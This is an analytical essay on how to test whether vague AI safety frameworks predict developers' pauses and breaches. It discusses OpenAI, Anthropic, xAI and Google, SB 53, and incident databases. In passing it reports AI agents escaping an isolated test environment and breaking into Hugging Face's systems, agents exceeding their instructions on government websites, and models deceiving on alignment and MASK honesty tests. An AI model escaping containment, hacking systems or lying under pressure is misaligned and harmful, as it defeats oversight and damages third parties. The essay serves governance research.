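Before Astra came up, some outside experts already thought an OpenAI model had crossed the Critical line. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), published on July 25, several of them apply the framework's definition to the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model involved had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

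The disagreement about the July model is still unresolved in the public record. Astra's case is not evidence that OpenAI conceded the point two weeks later. Astra had no part in the incident, and in September the company called it the first model it had designated as Critical.

Johnson also pointed out how OpenAI could defend its position. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A good vagueness score should predict this kind of dispute over meaning.

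A panel of experts could also provide a label that doesn't depend on the developer. A researcher could show the panel the public evidence about a model, preferably before the developer announces its own view, and use the majority verdict on whether the model meets the threshold as the label. The experts in the Fortune story are a poor substitute, because a journalist chose them and several work for groups that campaign on AI safety. A panel would also see only public evidence, which in July was one dramatic incident, while OpenAI had its own test results.

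### Whether the framework guaranteed anything

A year before the Astra pause, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that nothing in the framework bound OpenAI. They used affordance analysis, which studies what an object makes possible and for whom, to classify each provision by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. Of these, only a demand leaves no way to avoid the action.

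Coggins and colleagues found no requirements in OpenAI's framework. It requests tests for a small minority of the risks in a standard catalog of AI dangers, and it allows the chief executive to skip those tests and reject the advisory committee's recommendations. Coggins and colleagues have little confidence in the board as a check, partly because the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to lead the board committee that oversees these decisions.

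The Astra pause does not refute them, because their claim was about what OpenAI was free to do, and a company that pauses may have been just as free to continue. No number of pauses could prove that the framework guaranteed anything, though a single clear violation would prove that it did not.

The pause does count against the stronger claim that the framework makes no difference to OpenAI's behavior. The company announced restrictions within a day of its conclusion about Astra and cited the framework as the reason. But it had already paused some training in July without a Critical determination, and it faced other pressures. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered, but the framework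 probably had some influence, at least on how quickly OpenAI acted and what it told the public.

The affordance analysis would be hard to turn into a vagueness score for comparing developers. Any company can set aside its own voluntary policy, so every framework would fail on this standard, and a score that is the same for everyone can't predict who will pause. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not stating how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This criticism is easier to score, and scores could differ between developers because another developer's framework might state that.

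### Anthropic's determinations and delays

Anthropic made a similar determination without pausing. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, prescribed for that level. The safeguards were ready, so it released the model the same day. A researcher who counted only pauses would miss this case, although it is one of the clearer examples of a developer applying its own framework.

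In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. After that, a failure to pause could no longer contradict the commitment, much as a privacy policy that says "may" allows whatever the company does. Anthropic still paused some of its training, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on September 2. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

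Anthropic paused or delayed training at least twice in the year it dropped the commitment. The commitment may still have mattered, since models also became more capable in 2026 and there was a series of incidents. Anthropic might also have paused for longer under the old rule. But in a test, this case would count against the prediction that developers with weaker commitments pause less often.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has said that strict rules also create pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. If finding a capability means stopping work, the people doing the tests have a reason not to find it. A specific framework with a strict rule might therefore produce fewer positive determinations than a vague one, even if the models were equally dangerous. This pressure should have eased once Anthropic removed the commitment, so its determinations from before and after February 2026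 aren't fully comparable.

Companies may also face pressure in the other direction, because announcing that a model is too capable to release without special precautions advertises the model. Axios noted in August that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### A coding scheme for pauses

A yes-or-no label for "paused" would treat all these events as the same. Researchers could instead ask five questions about each one.

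1. *Did the framework require it?* The coder should use the version in force on the day and answer yes, no or unclear. An answer of "unclear" is informative, because it means that the text does not settle what the developer had to do.
2. *Was it full or partial?* A full pause stops all training or release of the model concerned. The coder should note what continued.
3. *Who decided?* It could be the developer's management, its board, a regulator or a court.
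4. *Did the developer announce it at the time?* If outsiders learn of pauses only when a company chooses to mention them later, the record will favor companies that like to talk about safety.
5. *What did it cost?* A pause that costs nothing is weak evidence of commitment, since a developer that is waiting for computer chips anyway could call the wait a pause.

Two people should code each case separately, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments, and should also record what triggered the pause, which isn't always clear. For example, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models in late September 2026. WGAU reports that this came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI itself links the pause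 to a different event, a model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to code. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), but on September 28 the company confirmed that it would not. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explains that it had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

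These tests measure how a model tends to behave, whereas the framework's thresholds are based on its capabilities. The framework also calls for protection against misaligned behavior by models with High or Critical capabilities, and a model that deceives people might fail that requirement. But OpenAI can meet the requirement in other ways, such as by monitoring the model closely, so it is unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to cancel the release or whether the company applied a higher standard of its own.

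Here is the scheme applied to each case.

| Case | Did the framework require it? | Full or partial? | Who decided? | Announced at the time? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | It required safeguards, not a pause | No pause | Anthropic | Yes | No announced delay |
| OpenAI, July 2026: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Unclear; experts disputed the model's level | Partial | OpenAI | Details on August 18 | Two weeks |
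| OpenAI, August 2026: Astra work below the new security standard | Yes, according to OpenAI; a strict reading required more | Partial | OpenAI | Yes | Later release, by an unknown amount |
| OpenAI, August 2026: largest planned training run | Unclear | Partial | OpenAI | While it was on hold | At least ten days |
| Anthropic, by September 2026: some training | No | Partial | Anthropic | Start date unclear | Unknown |
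| OpenAI, September 2026: training of its latest models | Unclear | Partial | OpenAI | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Full, for this model's release | OpenAI | Yes, on the day of a press report | The planned October release |
| Anthropic, November 2026: main training of its next model | No | Partial | Anthropic | Yes | At least six weeks |

The answers in the third column are all the same. Jackson approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making it. Validation against this table would therefore rely on labels that all depend on the judgment of the company whose framework is being tested.

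The first column matters most for testing a framework. Only the August restrictions on Astra have a reasonably clear link to a rule about pausing, and even that rule can be read in more than one way. Most of the other pauses are evidence of how cautious a company was that month, not of whether it keeps its written commitments.

The number of pauses also depends on how the coder counts. OpenAI's three entries for July and August could be counted as a single slowdown, because they overlapped and the company described them together. That would give OpenAI three events in three months instead of five. The coder should set the counting rule before anyone compares the totals with a vagueness score.

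Costs are the least reliable column. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It had not announced a release date for Astra before the slowdown, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned date, but a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for a better model. The length of a delay can also be a misleading measure of its effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

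### Why the absence of a pause is ambiguous

Most developers in most months don't announce a pause, and outsiders can't distinguish between the possible reasons. The model may not be capable enough to trigger a pause. It may be capable enough, but the developer reads the threshold leniently and decides that the model falls short. Or the developer may privately accept that the model has crossed the threshold and ignore the rule.

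For pauses that follow from a framework's threshold, the probability is roughly

$$P(\text{pause}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{declared} \mid \text{reached}) \times P(\text{pause} \mid \text{declared})$$

where "reached" means that the model really has the capability and "declared" means that the developer decides it does. Here are three invented developers.

| Developer | Model reaches the threshold | Developer declares it | Developer then pauses | Chance of a pause |
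|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has weaker models | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Reads the threshold leniently | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Ignores its own rule | 50% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

The first developer follows its framework every time, while the other two each fail to pause in four out of five cases where they should. But all three are equally likely to pause, so a researcher who counted pauses would rate them equally.

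Vagueness probably has its largest effect on the second term. Loose wording makes it easier for a developer to decide that a model is below the threshold, and hard for anyone to show that the decision was wrong. The developer's rule then never officially applies, so the developer has no broken rule on its record.

The formula also leaves out an innocent reason for not pausing, which is that a developer may already have adequate safeguards in place, as with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic made this argument again in mid-August 2026, when it maintained that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to slow down. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic was reported to have paused some training. That doesn't prove the August assessment was wrong, since the company may have learned something new in between.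 But a researcher who had used the assessment to code Anthropic as "no pause needed" would have been relying entirely on the company's own opinion of its safeguards.

To separate these explanations, researchers need evidence about capability that doesn't come from the developer's decision. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test Astra. If outside testers published their results for every major model, researchers could estimate the first term of the formula and limit the comparison to models that had probably reached a threshold. Developers could help by also publishing their determinations that a model had not reached a threshold, with the test results and the warning levels they had set in advance.

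The label could then be whether the developer applied the safeguards its framework required for a model that an outside party judged to have reached the threshold. This would exclude pauses unrelated to any commitment but include Anthropic's activation of safeguards in May 2025, which involved no pause. If nobody outside the developer has tested the model, the researcher should record the outcome as unknown and report the range of possible results, as with risks too vague to check.

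## Breaches of AI safety frameworks as outcome data

A researcher testing whether developers with vague safety frameworks break more promises needs a list of broken promises. News coverage of AI developers offers many candidates but often mixes four kinds of event.

A *proven breach* is conduct that contradicts the framework's text when the facts are undisputed, for example because the developer published them. In an *alleged breach*, someone claims that the developer broke its framework, but the facts or the meaning of the text are unsettled. A *harmful incident* is an event in which a model did damage, whether or not the developer's framework included a commitment to prevent it. A *legal action* is a lawsuit, investigation or official demand, and it may have nothing to do with the framework. For example, Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after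 the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and adults. Those lawsuits concern dangers outside the three areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers.

### xAI's numeric limit

The plainest breach so far involved a numerical criterion for releasing a model. xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published the criterion in a framework on August 20, 2025: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. The model first answers a question asked neutrally, which establishes what it believes, and then answers it again in a setting that encourages a false answer. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the first.

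Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. (A model card, or system card, is a developer's description of a model and its test results.) The card does not mention the limit. xAI wrote that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But xAI also explained in the card that customers can use the model for general chat, which is why it ran the test.

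The watchdog AI Lab Watch spotted the breach. Its article *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the limit had no exception for particular uses and that xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model because it acts on its own.

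xAI had a defense that it didn't use. Its framework describes the thresholds as ones the company "may utilize", and allows that the benefits of some releases may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Read generously, those sentences could excuse almost any result. "Broken" still seems the right label, because xAI stated the limit without conditions and did not claim an exception when it released the model. But the case shows why researchers should score each commitment separately. A score for the whole document would average a precise limit with the loose language around it.

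Coders should record how much a breach matters separately from how clear it is, because a clear breach isn't necessarily dangerous. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes may only be playing its part. AI Lab Watch argues that this kind of lying has little to do with whether a model would pursue goals of its own. It also considers the limit far too lenient, partly because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent.

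Even a numeric limit can be ambiguous or hard to check. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for a later xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with step-by-step reasoning turned on and 0.63 with it off. xAI's framework doesn't specify which setting counts. Its second limit was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a different test, but gives no result for the restricted questions. Outsiders can therefore tell that xAI broke one numeric promise with Grok Code Fast 1, but not whether it kept the other.

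xAI (2025) kept the honesty limit when it issued a new version of the framework in December 2025 to comply with California law. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using "a modified version" of MASK, so its new results may not be comparable with the old limit. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 has no MASK limit. The final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", a standard that a model lying 72 percent of the time would not clearly breach.

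### OpenAI's ambiguous wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, for models with high cyber capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests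 and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and that it was "confident" it had complied with California's law.

The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

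If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework whether or not the model was autonomous. On OpenAI's reading, whether it did depends on the model's autonomy, which nobody can yet measure well. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. The critics have the better argument that OpenAI could have clarified the text before releasing the model.

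OpenAI also exposed itself to this allegation by cautiously treating the model as High when the evidence was uncertain. If it had rated the model below High, the duty would not have applied, and critics would first have had to argue about the model's capabilities.

### Google's earlier evaluation

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

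When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results showed it could release Deep Think safely. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days people were using a model whose evaluation Google hadn't published.

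The inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. Part of the jump in the score may come from the extra time Deep Think spends on each problem. Google may also have kept its promise if it ran additional evaluations before the launch, since the wording Gallagher quotes is about running evaluations, not publishing them. Gallagher's article is the only detailed account of this case, and it comes from the group that made the allegation.

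### A label for promises nobody can check

The emissions-target study showed that researchers need a label for dropped promises beside "kept" and "broken". Safety frameworks need a fourth label, *cannot be determined*, for cases in which the public evidence doesn't show whether the developer complied. Coders should also record whether the obstacle is missing facts or the framework's wording. It is the wording if even full access to the developer's records wouldn't settle the matter.

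| Commitment | What happened | Developer's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: lies on fewer than half of MASK questions | Released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9 percent | No serious concern for a coding model | Broken |
| xAI: answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Published no result for Grok Code Fast 1 | None in the model card | Cannot be determined (facts) |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at the High level | Allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | Applies only to models with long-range autonomy | Cannot be determined (wording and facts) |
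| Google: evaluations after a material increase in performance | Cited an earlier model's evaluation for Deep Think | Earlier evaluation applied, and Google ran more | Cannot be determined (facts) |

Counting proven breaches penalizes frameworks that make precise commitments. Only xAI's honesty limit is labeled "broken", and it is the most precise of the four commitments whose outcome anyone can check. If xAI had promised "appropriate" honesty, the same test result for the same model would have led to a dispute over whether xAI had broken its commitment.

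Suppose two developers each make 20 promises and break 5 of them. One words its promises specifically enough for outsiders to check 16 of them, but outsiders can check only 4 of the other's. Each developer turns out to have broken a quarter of its checkable promises.

| | Specific developer | Vague developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promises broken | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Promises outsiders can check | 16 | 4 |
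| Breaches on record | 4 | 1 |
| Breaches as a share of checkable promises | 25% | 25% |
| Possible range for all 20 promises | 20–40% | 5–85% |

The specific developer has four times as many recorded breaches as the vague one for the same conduct. Dividing by the number of checkable promises removes the bias in this example, but only because the promises that outsiders can't check were broken at about the same rate as the others. The ranges in the last row are calculated in the same way as those for risks too vague to check. They don't assume that the two rates are similar, but the vague developer's range is too wide to be much use.

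A vagueness score will almost certainly correlate with the new "cannot be determined" label when that label is applied because of a framework's wording, since both measure how unclear the text is. That correlation would support the score's construct validity, but it wouldn't show that developers with vague frameworks behave worse.

### California's SB 53

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mostly risked criticism. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect that January. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Breaking one's own framework can therefore be illegal, though xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the law took effect. New York and Illinois have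 since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The law leaves the content of the promises largely to the developer. The Midas Project's founder described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that fears a fine therefore has a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. This document is much less detailed than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Researchers need to decide which document to score, and match each alleged breach to the document that contains the promise. Otherwise they could score the voluntary policy and test that score against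 violations of the legal one.

OpenAI also has two documents. The second, a Frontier Governance Framework published in May 2026 to comply with the law, led to another allegation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that this framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each.

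In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog, published an analysis alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times because it published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra. The complaint was not a court filing and did not concern the pause in work on Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

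Anyone can check that the system cards contain no tiers. Whether this is a breach depends on what OpenAI's framework requires. If OpenAI must *publish* the tiers, their absence is a breach. If it must only *assign* them, it may have done so privately, and the label is "cannot be determined". A coder should settle this from the framework's text, not a news summary.

Researchers shouldn't conclude that a developer complied just because they know of no prosecution. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

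### The Hugging Face incident and the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) relays the state's account that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. A coder who relied only on OpenAI's statement could easily record the harm as smaller than it was.

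This incident caused harm, but that alone doesn't make it a breach, because developers don't promise in their safety frameworks that nothing will go wrong. The alleged breach is that OpenAI developed the model without the stronger safeguards its framework requires at the Critical level, which some experts thought the model had already reached. A developer can also breach its framework without causing harm, as xAI apparently did.

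The incident also fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reports, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

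A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 concerns public nuisances, which are harms to rights that a whole community shares. The state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the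 alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it has obstructed the state's investigation.

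No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

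Even a ruling for the state might not prove a breach of OpenAI's safety framework. "Internal policies" could include security rules that OpenAI never published, and a court can find a public nuisance without deciding that OpenAI broke a published commitment. A settlement might leave the facts undecided. The most useful outcome for validating a vagueness score would be a finding on whether OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, because the court would have to compare those statements with the company's internal records.

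The size of a penalty would be a poor measure of how serious the conduct was. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the civil penalty would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements instead could give a very different total for the same conduct.

### Incident databases and official reports

Researchers could use databases of AI incidents to study a broader set of outcomes. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify those reports. To check the classifications, two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT gives incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers'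 experience as likely reasons for the disagreement.

Several models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. With better instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on all five of the project's classification schemes. But the team developed the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test, and the experts' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard. MIT plans a larger study.

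The bigger problem for this purpose is that the tracker doesn't record whether the developer had promised to prevent the event. It classifies incidents by severity of harm, level of risk under EU law, cause, and type of risk in broad and narrow categories. A researcher would have to add the missing information by comparing each incident with the developer's framework in force on the day. Most breaches would never enter the database anyway, because a skipped evaluation or a test score above a limit harms nobody directly.

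Official reports could fill some of the gaps. As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public can report incidents too. But the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office's annual summaries, due from 2027, will contain only anonymized totals.

| Source | Who reports | To whom | What becomes public |
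|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Journalists, researchers and members of the public | The database's editors | The collected reports |
| SB 53 incident reports | Developers and members of the public | California Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized totals |
| Voluntary disclosures | The developer | The public | Whatever the developer chooses |
| State investigations | The developer, under subpoena | The attorney general | Whatever appears in court filings |
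| Whistleblowers | Employees | Officials or the press | Depends on who receives the report |

Anonymized totals would show how many incidents happened across the industry but not which developers had them, so researchers couldn't match incidents with developers' vagueness scores. To do that, they would need confidential access to the reports or a rule requiring that developers be named after a delay. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and for officials to verify developers' claims. That would help regulators, but it would help outside researchers only if the results became public.

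The California lawsuit gives a rare indication of how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public record contained at most about a third of the incidents. This share corresponds to the detection rate in the formula for restatements and lawsuits, but it applies to incidents rather than breaches.

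The larger figure also makes developers harder to compare. No similar count exists for companies that California hasn't investigated, so comparing OpenAI's 80 incidents with another developer's public disclosures would mean comparing companies under different levels of scrutiny. Counts of alleged breaches also depend on scrutiny. AI Lab Watch found xAI's breach, and the Midas Project made the allegations against OpenAI and Google described here. A developer could break its promises and still have a clean record if neither group follows it closely or if it publishes too little for them to check. xAI's breach came to light only because the company published the 71.9 percent figure itself.

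Employees are the most likely source of evidence about whether a developer kept promises that outsiders can't observe, such as a promise to monitor its agents during testing. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee who sees a breach but doesn't qualify has less reason to report it, and if nobody reports it, coders would have to label that promise "cannot be determined".

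## How to test a vagueness score on a dozen AI developers

Researchers can start from existing ratings of safety frameworks. The most detailed are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025, revised March 2026).

### What the most detailed ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: how the developer identifies risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

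Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The other seven scored between 8 and 18 percent, with Cohere last. A framework that used the best of the 12 companies' texts for each criterion would score 51 percent.

These scores only partly measure vagueness. One criterion is whether the developer has an executive in charge of risk, and a developer without one loses points however clearly it writes. Other criteria concern wording, such as whether the framework gives numbers for its capability thresholds. To test a vagueness score, a researcher should select the wording criteria beforehand and reverse the scale, so that a high number means vague text.

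Stelling and colleagues also warn that a framework may not reflect what the developer does. A developer with strong practices and sparse documents would score too low, and one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them would score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They suggest that future work examine how commitments correlate with practice, which is still needed to test the scores.

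Small differences between the scores mean little. The study gives OpenAI's governance score as 35 percent in its results and 39 percent in its discussion. With the higher figure, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a careful tester would have someone else rescore that framework.

### Whether other ratings agree

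If two ratings measure the same quality, they should rank developers similarly. Two other projects rate some of the companies that the vagueness score covers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) scores companies on a wider range of actions, including how they plan for dangerous capabilities and what they disclose about risks. Five developers appear in both projects and have a vagueness score.

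| Developer | SaferAI framework score | 2026 index, framework grade | 2026 index, overall (out of 4.3) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | 3% |

The rank correlation between the SaferAI scores and the index's framework grades is 0.9, because only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement isn't strong support for the scores, because the index's panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. It mainly shows that different people reach similar verdicts when they start from the same material.

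AI Lab Watch provides a more independent check. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's, but two unrelated rankings of five developers would agree at least this well about 12 percent of the time. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in more detail how the company models risks and monitors released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

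That explanation is plausible, and it means the other ratings are poor substitutes for a vagueness score. The overall index includes a company's record of safety incidents, so using it to predict incidents would be partly circular. Stein-Perlman has doubts about such numbers in general, and writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that the scorecard is mostly "a collection of information".

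Raters can also disagree about a single rule. Stelling and colleagues give xAI the highest score of any developer, 50 percent, on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the same 12 developers by the research group METR, doesn't include xAI among the eight with conditions for halting development. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that covers a model still in training.

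### The two pausers at the top of the list

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest framework scores, and both have publicly paused some of their training. If the score had nothing to do with pausing, the chance that the two developers that paused would also have the top two scores would be 1 in 66, or 1.5 percent. This is because there are $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ ways to choose two developers out of 12, and only one of those pairs has the top two scores.

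This calculation assumes that none of the other ten has paused, but at least two have come close to pausing. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public in September, which limited release rather than training. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse model for months. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *Meta扎克伯格：当安全需要时，AI实验室可自行放缓研发*, adds that the purpose was to strengthen safety and security.

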